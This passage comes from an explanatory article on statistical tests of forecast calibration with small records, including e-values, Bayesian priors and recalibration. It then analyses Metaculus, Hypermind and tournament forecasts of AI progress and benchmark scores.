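Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. If all ten of the 70% events happened but only six of the ten 90% events did, the total would be 16, exactly as forecast. Bröcker points out that forecasts are generally inadequate for making decisions if only their average matches the average outcome. His test sorts the forecasts by stated probability, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and forecasts, and uses that total's largest distance from zero. In this example, the running total would reach +3 after the 70% forecasts and then fall back to zero. The distribution he derives for this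 largest distance holds only for large samples, but an evaluator with a small record can simulate the distribution instead.

An evaluator can use simulation to test a forecast record with any score. As with consistency bars, the evaluator simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated records that score at least as badly as the real one.

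Metaculus has run a simulation of this kind on its own AI questions, which the next section covers. For the 20 forecasts of 80%, the Brier score depends only on how many events happened, so the simulation gives 0.032 again. With mixed probabilities it also matters which events failed to happen. The table compares three possible records for the ten 70% forecasts and ten 90% forecasts, whose expected Brier score is 0.15 if they are reliable:

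| 70% events that happened | 90% events that happened | Brier score | Chance of a total this low | Chance of a Brier score this bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.29 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.23 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.21 | 59% | 15% |

A failure at 90% raises the Brier score by twice as much as a failure at 70%, so only one of the two tests would reject the record in the middle row. Neither test would reject the record in the last row, despite its errors at both probabilities.

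### How correlation weakens the result

The exact test treats the 20 outcomes as independent. A simple way to model correlated outcomes is to draw one success rate for the whole record from a distribution centred on 80%, and draw all 20 outcomes at that rate. The more the rate varies between records, the more the outcomes within a record tend to go the same way.

| How the 20 outcomes are related | Chance of 12 or fewer successes |
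|---|---|
| Independent | 3.2% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between each pair | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 14% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 18% |
| Five independent groups of four, each going all one way | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the record unremarkable. The last row could represent five model releases that each settled four questions. Twelve successes would then mean that three of the five releases turned out as forecast, which is hardly surprising when the forecaster expected four. Evaluators of AI forecasts should report the result under several assumed correlations, because a result that is significant only under independence is weak evidence.

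### Testing after every outcome

The exact test also requires the evaluator to fix the number of outcomes in advance. This is awkward for AI forecasts because questions resolve one by one and people look at the record as it grows. If an evaluator ran the test after each of the 20 outcomes and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 5%, they would wrongly reject a reliable forecaster about 11% of the time. The error rate would keep rising with more questions.

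Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are reliable, so a large e-value is evidence against them. It can be understood as the capital of a sceptic who starts with 1 and bets against the forecaster at odds set by the forecaster's own probabilities. If the forecasts are reliable, the sceptic can't expect to make money.

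To construct the bet, the sceptic names an alternative probability q in advance. As Henzi and colleagues show, an event forecast at p then multiplies the capital by

- q/p if it happens
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

Suppose that the sceptic thinks the 80% events really happen 60% of the time. Each success multiplies the capital by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. If 80% is right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 12 successes and 8 failures, the capital is

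0.75<sup>12</sup> × 2<sup>8</sup> = 8.1.

If the forecasts are reliable, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). The sceptic can therefore check after every outcome and reject reliability at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. The final capital of 8.1 is too low to reject reliability at that level.

The order of the outcomes can change the verdict. If five of the first six events had not happened, the capital would have been 24 after the sixth, and the sceptic could have rejected reliability at that point. Later successes would not have undone the rejection. The evaluator has to use the order in which the questions resolved, because rearranging them might produce an order in which the capital reaches 20 by luck.

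The freedom to look at any time makes the test less sensitive. The table compares it with the exact test over 20 independent outcomes:

| Method | Rejects a reliable forecaster | Rejects one whose 80% events happen 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test, once at the end | 3% | 58% |
| E-value, once at the end | 1% | 40% |
| E-value, after every outcome | 2% | 45% |

In Arnold and colleagues' simulations with 360 outcomes, e-values detected faults about as often as standard tests when the evaluator could stop early, but less often when the evaluator looked only at the end. I would accept that lower detection rate for a record that will keep growing, because e-values can be updated for years without correcting for repeated looks. An evaluator with a closed record of 20 outcomes should use the exact test.

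### Choosing the bet

The alternative of 60% was the best choice in hindsight because it equals the observed frequency, so no single alternative would have reached 20 at the end. An alternative of 70% would have given 5.2, and one of 50% would have given 5.4. A sceptic who had bet on 90%, expecting the forecaster to be too cautious, would have been left with 0.016. The sceptic's capital can be expected to grow only if the true frequency is on the same side of the forecast as the alternative. A sceptic who is unsure of the direction can split the capital equally between 60% and 90%, which here would have given 4.1.

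With a long record, the sceptic can learn the alternative from the data. Henzi and colleagues use half of the forecasts to estimate the true frequencies, then bet on the other half. In their tests on records of 1,024 forecasts or more, this method detected faults less often than the traditional test, mainly because the alternative is hard to estimate. Twenty forecasts are too few to split, so the alternative has to come from outside the record.

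Related questions need a different calculation. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, but their product is guaranteed to be an e-value only if they are independent or each bet is fair given the outcomes before it. For the five model releases that settled four questions each, the sceptic should average the four multipliers within each release and then multiply the five averages. If three releases went well, with an average of 0.75 each, and two went badly, with an average of 2 each, the result is 0.75³ × 2² = 1.7, which is almost no evidence.

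Overlapping forecasts, such as one-year forecasts made every month, need similar care. Arnold and colleagues would divide these into 12 series, one for each calendar month, multiply the values within each series, and average the 12 products. Someone who wants to be able to stop the test at any time needs a higher threshold. At the 5% level, the highest values reached so far in the 12 series must average about 135 instead of 20.

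The method extends to ensembles, and Allen and colleagues use it to test forecasts of wind speed over Europe. An outcome can take any of five ranks relative to a four-member ensemble, and it multiplies the capital by five times the probability that the alternative gives to its rank. If the sceptic bets that the ensemble has half the right spread, an outcome outside the ensemble's range multiplies the capital by about 1.55, while one between the two middle members multiplies it by about 0.55. If the sceptic is right, the capital would typically take about 30 outcomes to reach 20.

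A falling e-value doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable. Arnold and colleagues tested wind forecasts for Schwerin, in northern Germany, from 2009 to early 2014. The e-value was above 10 million at the end of 2011 but close to zero at the end of the test, and the histogram of PIT values for the whole period looked almost flat. Yet the forecasts were biased throughout. The direction of the bias reversed at about the end of 2011, and the e-value fell because it was calculated using the pattern in earlier outcomes. AI forecasters who overcorrect after a surprising year could produce the same result.

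### Estimating how often the events happen

A test measures how surprising the record would be if the forecaster were reliable. A Bayesian analysis is more practical because it estimates how often events the forecaster gives an 80% chance are likely to happen. It combines the record with a prior, which is what the evaluator believed before seeing the record.

The usual prior for a frequency is the beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and works as if the evaluator had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. An evaluator who expects the forecaster to be roughly reliable might choose Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80% and counts as much as ten earlier outcomes. Adding the 12 successes and 8 failures gives Beta(20, 10), which has a mean of 67%. Under this distribution, there is a 95% chance that the true frequency lies between 49% and 82%, and only about a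 5% chance that it is 80% or more.

Another evaluator could reach quite a different estimate from the same 20 outcomes:

| Prior | Earlier outcomes it is worth | Estimated frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all frequencies equally likely | 2 | 59% | 38–78% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 67% | 49–82% |
| Beta(80, 20) | 100 | 77% | 69–84% |

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed 60%. With Beta(80, 20), the prior gets five sixths of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects what the evaluator already believed. That would be reasonable if the prior came from 100 similar forecasts by the same person. If it came from a general impression that the person is careful, the narrow interval would be misleading. Evaluators should publish the estimate under several priors, and readers should give little weight to conclusions that change with the prior.

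These estimates also assume that the outcomes are independent. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.1, the 20 outcomes are equivalent to about 7 independent ones. Using 7 instead of 20 raises the estimate under the Beta(8, 2) prior from 67% to about 72%, because the prior then outweighs the data.

### When to pool related questions

Suppose ten of the 20 questions concerned coding, where eight events happened, and ten concerned robotics, where four did. Pooling them gives one estimate of 60% for both subjects. Separating them gives 80% for coding and 40% for robotics, each from only ten outcomes. The record is too short to show which is better. If the true frequency were the same for both subjects, coding would come out at least this far ahead about 8% of the time.

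Pooling forecasts on two kinds of question is justified when the evaluator had no reason, before seeing the outcomes, to expect different errors on each kind. Pooling is easier to defend when one person made the forecasts by the same method, at similar lead times, about similar events. It is hard to defend pooling software and robotics forecasts from someone who works in software and follows robotics from the news.

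Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. If the evaluator gives the overall 60% the weight of ten outcomes, the estimates become 70% for coding and 50% for robotics. The right weight depends on how much reliability usually varies between subjects. With dozens of subjects, the evaluator could estimate that variation from the data, but with only two they have to rely on judgement.

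Forecasts of flu epidemics show why the choice of group matters. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, studied 27 forecasters over nine seasons in the United States. Some forecasters expected too little change from week to week, so their forecasts were too low before a season's peak and too high after it. Pooling a whole season would have mixed these opposite errors, so for each forecast the researchers pooled only forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same date, across all locations.

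### Comparing a forecaster with a simple baseline

A short record can also show whether a forecaster beats a simple baseline. Suppose 70% of similar past events happened, so the baseline gives every new event a 70% chance. On the 20 questions, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.28 and the baseline's is 0.25, so the forecaster did worse (lower scores are better).

The comparison should be made question by question. The forecaster scores 0.05 better than the baseline on each success and 0.15 worse on each failure. On average, the baseline scores 0.03 better, with a standard error of 0.022. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.079, because it would ignore that both scores worsen on the same failures. Pairing the scores removes this shared variation, which makes it one of the most efficient uses of a small record. Siegert (2017) cites work by DelSole and Tippett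 showing that common tests for comparing climate forecasts wrongly treat the competing forecasts as independent, which can invalidate the results.

Even with pairing, the baseline's lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. But if a forecaster can't beat the baseline over a longer record, people have little reason to prefer the forecaster's probabilities, even if a test doesn't reject their reliability.

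### Passing a test with a small record

The exact test is good at exposing gross overconfidence but poor at exposing moderate errors. It rejects reliability at the 5% level when 12 or fewer of the 20 events happen. The chance of this depends on the true frequency:

| How often the "80%" events really happen | Chance that the test rejects reliability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 23% |
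| 80% | 3% |

A forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points too high would pass about three times out of four. If one more event had happened in the invented record, making 13 out of 20, the forecaster would have passed with a p-value of 0.087. But 13 out of 20 is compatible with any true frequency from 41% to 85%, so passing would be weak evidence that the forecaster is well calibrated.

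Larger samples don't always help if the test is poorly suited to the fault. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) applied calibration bands to models that included two known to overfit, meaning they had learned random noise in their training data. Among the data splits tested, the bands flagged these two only when 60% of the data went into training.

To get positive evidence of reliability, an evaluator must use the reversed test from the section on reliability diagrams. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the evaluator would need about 70 independent forecasts at 80%, even if exactly 80% of the events happened.

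Showing the shape of the whole reliability curve takes far more resolved forecasts. If the 20 forecasts were spread over five probabilities, each point would rest on four outcomes. Three successes out of four are compatible with any true frequency from 19% to 99%, so almost any curve would fit. According to *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, a usefully narrow band around the whole curve requires about 5,000 observations. With 20 outcomes, an evaluator can reasonably test whether events happen less often than forecast overall, but not whether the forecaster is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

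### Why correcting forecasts can make them worse

Recalibration means adjusting forecasts in light of past outcomes. For example, if 12 of a forecaster's 20 "80%" forecasts came true, a reader might treat the next "80%" as 60%. This adjustment improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is below 70%, the midpoint between 60% and 80%. Updating the Beta(8, 2) prior on the 20 outcomes gives about a 64% probability that it is, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the adjustment makes the expected score worse.

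In general, replacing a forecast with an observed frequency trades the forecaster's error for the luck in the sample. If the true frequency is t, leaving an 80% forecast alone adds (0.8 − t)² to the expected Brier score, while replacing it with the frequency from n outcomes adds t(1 − t)/n on average. For forecasts that are too high, the correction pays off only if the error is larger than this:

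| Past outcomes | Error needed before the correction helps on average |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points |
| 20 | 10 points |
| 100 | 4 points |

Using the Bayesian estimate of 67% instead of 60% makes the correction smaller and safer. Rumack and colleagues apply the same caution to full distributions. They combine a flexible correction, a simpler two-parameter one, and no correction, choosing the weights based on performance in other seasons. Including the uncorrected forecast keeps the method from overcorrecting when the sample is small.

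Correcting forecasts of a number can also make their intervals too narrow. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, corrected annual temperature forecasts using the previous 25 years of forecasts and observations. When they treated the fitted correction as exact, 90% intervals contained the outcome only 81% of the time. When they allowed for uncertainty in the correction, the intervals widened and coverage rose to 89%.

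An overfitted correction can appear to work. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts* (2024) describes a correction to weather forecasts made weeks ahead. The correction removed an apparent flaw by fitting random variation in the observations, and the corrected forecasts then varied with lead time in ways that made no physical sense.

More data would not fix a correction learned from the wrong kind of forecast. Rumack and colleagues improved nearly all of the flu forecasters' predictions one to four weeks ahead, but only about three quarters of the forecasters' predictions about the whole season, such as when it would peak. Late in a season the peak has usually passed, so forecasters are almost certain of the answer and almost always right. A correction trained on those late forecasts also makes forecasts from earlier in the season more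 confident, even though the peak is still unknown then. The same could happen with AI questions if someone corrects year-ahead forecasts using a record made up mostly of forecasts from the last few weeks before each deadline.

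## How reliable have Metaculus forecasts on AI questions been?

Up to mid-2023, the Metaculus community forecast AI developments somewhat better than someone who said 50% every time. Too few questions had resolved to show how reliable its probabilities were, but its ranges on numeric questions looked too narrow in one early sample. These findings come from analyses published between 2021 and 2023, none of which covers questions that resolved after June 2023.

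### An outside check in 2021

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a study of all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus. For each question, he used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through the time it was open. This counted every question once and avoided the final days, when the answer is often obvious. By that point, the median question had only 39 predictions on the main site and 12 on a separate site for AI questions.

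Dillon analysed 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 occurred. Using the Poisson-binomial distribution, he calculated that if the probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, 11 or fewer developments would occur only 2.5% of the time. He was looking for bias in either direction, which calls for a two-sided test, and that would double the figure to just under 5%.

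Dillon also warned that AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, the chance of 11 or fewer would be roughly 12%. He concluded that there was weak evidence that the community expected too much progress, which seems right. All the questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of longer forecasts.

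The Brier score gave no sign of this bias. The community scored 0.2027, and a reliable forecaster giving the same probabilities would expect 0.2032. The gap between the actual and expected scores is the average of

(o − p)(1 − 2p),

where p is the forecast and o is the outcome. If events happen 10 percentage points less often than forecast at every probability, the forecasts of 30% score better than expected and those of 70% score worse by the same amount. A general tendency to expect too much can therefore cancel out of the score. Someone who had given every development a 27% chance, the share that actually occurred, would have scored 0.196 and narrowly beaten the community, though nobody knew that share in advance.

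### Ranges that were too narrow

The study also covered 16 resolved questions about numbers, such as how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. Dillon arranged the scales so that one end always meant faster progress or less safety. A reliable forecaster's outcomes should fall about equally often into each quarter of the forecast distribution:

| Where the outcome fell | Outcomes | Expected |
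|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 8 | 4 |
| Second quarter | 0 | 4 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 4 |
| Slowest quarter | 6 | 4 |

Only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the central 50% range. With reliable, independent forecasts, the chance of two or fewer is

(1 + 16 + 120) / 2<sup>16</sup> = 0.2%.

This is much stronger evidence than the shortfall on the yes-or-no questions, and it relies less on the assumption that outcomes are independent. Even if the 16 outcomes came in eight pairs that always hit or missed the range together, the chance would be only 3.5%.

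Plotted as a rank histogram with four bars, the table forms a deep U. Dillon concluded that the ranges were too narrow. Forecasts that were too high on some subjects and too low on others could also produce this shape, and 16 outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right. Both hits were questions about the number of papers, which he thought people could forecast by extending a trend. Some misses had causes outside AI research. For example, one forecast was far off because bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI systems.

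### Why early arrivals were misleading

Dillon's other 41 questions were about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them before the community's median date and five before the forecast's 25th percentile. Taken alone, these results suggest that AI progressed much faster than forecasters expected.

But a record this young contains mostly early arrivals because of censoring. Dillon therefore went back to all 41 questions and checked what chance the community had given each event of happening by the time of his study:

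| Chance of arriving by then | Questions | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even using the lowest probability in each row, the forecasts implied at least 5.75 expected arrivals among the 11 questions in the top three rows, but there were four. Nobody can judge the bottom row, because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast and couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 20% chance. The correction changed the conclusion from "much faster than forecast" to "slightly slower, if anything".

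A single disputed question could weaken even that conclusion. Commenters thought one of the three late events in the top row might already have happened. If each of the five events in that row had a 75% chance of happening on time, two or fewer would do so about 10% of the time, but three or fewer would do so 37% of the time. Unresolved questions were also a wider problem. Someone who had written many AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so.

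### Metaculus's own analysis in 2023

On 30 May 2023, Metaculus (2023) published an analysis of its own record, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with a range of possible answers. Metaculus scored two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and is also "extremised", or moved towards certainty, to correct for forecasters' habitual errors.

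| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 range questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads its probability evenly over every range. Metaculus rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, so a single-value forecast that missed by 9.6% of the range would get a CRPS of 0.096. To see how much luck could matter, Metaculus redrew the set of 88 questions at random many times. The forecasts scored as badly as the uninformed forecast in fewer than 0.1% of these redrawn sets.

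This shows that the community knew something about the answers, but a uniform forecast is easy to beat. The question writer chooses the range, and including many implausible values makes the uniform forecast worse. The uniform forecast scores 0.083 if the result lands in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lands at either end. A line through past results would often have been harder to beat.

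Metaculus also concluded that forecasters did better on range questions than on yes-or-no questions. This may be correct, since the community's score was 44% lower than the uninformed forecast's on range questions and 17% lower on yes-or-no questions. But Metaculus based its conclusion on an unfair comparison between a CRPS of 0.096 on range questions and a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. The CRPS averages Brier scores over every threshold in the range, and many thresholds are easy, so even the uninformed forecast scores better on range questions.

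Extremising, which moves forecasts towards certainty, may explain why the Metaculus Prediction did better than the community on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on ranges. It helps when forecasts are too cautious but does harm when they are already too narrow. A Metaculus researcher commented on the analysis that the community had been overconfident on the range questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased the overconfidence. The CRPS penalises such errors much less heavily than the logarithmic score does, so a good average CRPS is compatible with Dillon's finding that the ranges were too narrow.

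### The diagram and the simulation

Metaculus checked reliability with a diagram of the 64 yes-or-no questions, drawing a 50% confidence interval around each observed frequency. About half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, where observed frequency equals forecast probability, as expected for a reliable forecaster. But with so few questions, the diagram was unlikely to reveal moderate miscalibration. If the questions were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about six. If three of those six resolved "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency would run from 12% to 88%.

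Metaculus then ran a simulation of the kind described in the previous section, treating the average Community Prediction for each question as its true probability. The simulated Brier score was worse than the community's score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A reliable forecaster would therefore usually score better than the community did, but a score this bad would not be unusual.

The simulation's results are consistent with the forecasts being reliable, though Metaculus said it was not claiming perfect reliability. The simulation also assumed that the 64 outcomes were independent. Metaculus' later article *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* treats correlation between questions as one of the main problems to solve.

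Metaculus was assessing its own product. A reader pointed out this conflict of interest and asked for the data and code so others could reproduce the results. The researcher directed the reader to Metaculus's public data interface and offered to share the code. Outsiders could therefore check the scores, and one had already obtained nearly the same figure for the community.

### Was the community "near chance"?

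The dispute began in March 2023, when *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the platform's dates for general AI. Guy Raveh replied that such forecasts were no more reliable than chance. When another commenter, Gabriel Mukobi, asked which baseline he meant, Raveh answered that the forecasts were no more informative than a coin flip between two periods. The same month, Vasco Grilo reported that the community had a Brier score of 0.237 in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, which he judged close to random.

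Metaculus objected that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. Grilo's April follow-up, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, supports Metaculus's more favorable figure, with a score of 0.210 for the 64 questions. But 46 of them were in the disputed category, so it was not a small subset of the yes-or-no record. The category scored 0.234 in the follow-up, so the other 18 questions averaged about 0.15 and account for the whole difference between the two sides' figures.

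They also disagreed about what counts as chance. The possible baselines have quite different scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities between 0% and 100% | 0.333 on average |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| Share of "yes" answers among earlier questions in the same categories | 0.248 |
| Community, "artificial intelligence" category | 0.234–0.237 |
| Community, all 64 AI questions | 0.207–0.210 |

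Random probabilities would score 0.207 or better on 64 independent questions less than once in a thousand attempts, so Metaculus was right to call guessing an untenable explanation for the community's score. Answering 50% every time is a harder baseline to beat. The community beat it by 0.043, and for a reliable forecaster the standard error of the average score over 64 independent questions is at most 0.031. Correlated outcomes could make the error larger, so the lead is real but not overwhelming evidence of skill.

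In his follow-up, Grilo expressed the 0.210 score as a typical error, equivalent to saying 54.2% for every event that happens and 45.8% for every one that doesn't. He argued that replacing 50% with either number would seldom change a decision, though he acknowledged that the benefit would be greater on individual questions. This comparison may understate how useful the forecasts were. A reliable forecaster who says 30% for half of the questions and 70% for the other half also has an expected score of 0.21, and those probabilities could easily change a decision.

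Metaculus likewise pointed out that a perfectly reliable forecaster would expect a score of about 0.207 on events with a true probability of 29% or 71%. It suspected that AI questions were harder than most. The community did score better across all subjects, at 0.127, but this doesn't show that AI questions were harder, because the community might have known less about AI.

However, a forecaster can be perfectly reliable and still be near chance, like Forecaster A in the first section, who had no discrimination. Metaculus was therefore wrong to argue that if the data can't reject perfect reliability, nobody can conclude that the community was near chance. The simulation responds to the criticism that the forecasts are unreliable, but the comparison with 0.25 is needed to judge whether they were near chance.

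### How lead time and the moment of scoring change the result

Much of the disagreement arises because people score forecasts at different times. In the "artificial intelligence" category, the community's forecasts scored 0.198 at resolution, about 0.235 when averaged over each question's lifetime, and 0.248 a tenth of the way through it. The score at resolution looks clearly better than that of always forecasting 50%, but the early score looks no better.

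Each of these moments is a valid choice, but they measure different things. The score at resolution includes forecasts made when the answer was nearly known. An average over the question's life mixes many lead times, and a forecast that stood for two thirds of that life gets two thirds of the weight. Scoring at a fixed fraction of the question's life can also mix very different lead times, since a tenth of the way through is 70 days before the end of one question and several years before the end of another.

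Scoring at a fixed lead time is clearer, but few questions last long enough. In the discussion under Leong's post, Grilo gave these figures for the "artificial intelligence" category:

| When scored | Questions | Community Brier score | Metaculus Prediction Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month before | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months before | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
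| 1 year before | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years before | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

Grilo noted that the Metaculus community seems to lose all its advantage over a constant 50% forecast at lead times of six months or more, but 13 questions are too few to establish this. The standard error of a reliable forecaster's average score over 13 independent questions can be as large as 0.07, so a score of 0.254 is compatible with either moderate skill or no skill.

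The rows cover different questions, which may explain why the Metaculus Prediction appears to get better as the lead time grows. Questions that close within months drop out of the lower rows, and the ones that remain may be easier. Grilo found that, across all subjects, longer-lived questions were more likely to resolve "no", which makes it easier to score well by giving low probabilities. A fair test would take only the 13 questions that lasted at least a year and score them all at every lead time.

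Even across all subjects, Metaculus had few long-range forecasts to score. Grilo could score 1,710 questions at resolution, but only 334 one year before resolution and eight at five years before.

### A tournament with opposite biases

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid Metaculus to run a tournament of AI questions with cash prizes. In a 2023 analysis for Open Philanthropy, Javier Prieto examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. He calculated the PIT value of each outcome under the Metaculus Prediction, reversing the scale for questions where lower numbers meant faster progress.

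The PIT values for all the questions together were compatible with an even spread, so the forecasts seemed unbiased overall. Within individual subjects, however, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could have been chance. Hamill warned that opposite biases can cancel out in this way when forecasts are pooled.

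The pooled test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, was also weak. It measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of PIT values and an even one. With 69 independent outcomes, it rejects reliability at the 5% level only if that gap exceeds about 16 percentage points. Prieto found another departure from reliability that the test did not detect. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. A reliable forecaster's results would fall between those percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. As in Dillon's sample, this suggests that some ranges were too narrow.

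Prieto concluded that the Metaculus Prediction had only narrowly beaten chance, because about 70% of the forecasts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than a uniform forecast would. A Metaculus employee responded in the comments on the forum version of the analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a uniform forecast on only two-thirds of throws, because it rightly gives low probabilities to totals such as 2 and 12. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that the forecasters did badly.

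The employee also objected to Prieto scoring the forecasts as they stood when each question closed. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus (higher is better here). Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so its forecasters faced a harder task. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat, but found no clear sign that questions with longer lead times had worse scores within the tournament.

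Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had been biased toward underestimating benchmark progress up to then. He was less sure about a bias in forecasts of computing power, where the largest misses came from a temporary rise in GPU prices. He also expected that forecasters had already begun to predict faster benchmark progress in response, so raising later forecasts by the size of the old error could correct the same mistake twice.

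## Have forecast ranges for AI benchmarks contained the results?

Forecasters' ranges missed the results by a wide margin on two language-model benchmarks in 2022. In a later survey about 2025, roughly four in five individual ranges contained the results, close to the 80% that respondents intended. But that survey covers only seven results, and some newer forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

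The oldest of these records comes from Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In August 2021 his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, forecasters expected 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecast distributions. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested video recognition and images altered to fool AI systems, were less extreme. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast.

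The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a system whose developers published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

Hypermind also limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit, his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result. For MATH, he was about 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without this limit. The 2022 result on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

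The next year's forecasts were more accurate. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Metaculus had given similar forecasts. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but missed the MMLU result for the second year running. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), says that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress in the experiment as a whole, but this fits the first year much better than the second. Two good results are still weak evidence of reliability, because a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain only half of the results would get two out of two a quarter of the time.

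### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy.

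By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three were benchmark scores for 2024, including one on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

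| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Institute's summary doesn't define the probabilities in the table, so it's unclear how bad they are. Each could be the chance that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. The PIT value would then be 1 minus that probability. For the superforecasters, that gives 0.91 on MATH, 0.93 on MMLU and 0.80 on QuALITY, and for the experts, 0.79, 0.75 and 0.57. All six values are above 0.5, so both groups would have underestimated progress on every benchmark.

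The numbers could also be the probability of a bin, such as a score between 85% and 90%. A low probability would then not by itself be a sign of error, because a forecast spread evenly over ten bins gives 10% to whichever bin contains the result. We also couldn't work out the PIT values from the table. The first reading seems more likely, because the Institute presents the probabilities as evidence that the scores were much higher than anticipated.

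On that reading, the three benchmark scores are fairly strong evidence against the superforecasters. A reliable forecaster's probabilities of "at least this high" are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For three independent outcomes, the chance that they add up to some total s or less, where s is at most 1, is

s³ / 6.

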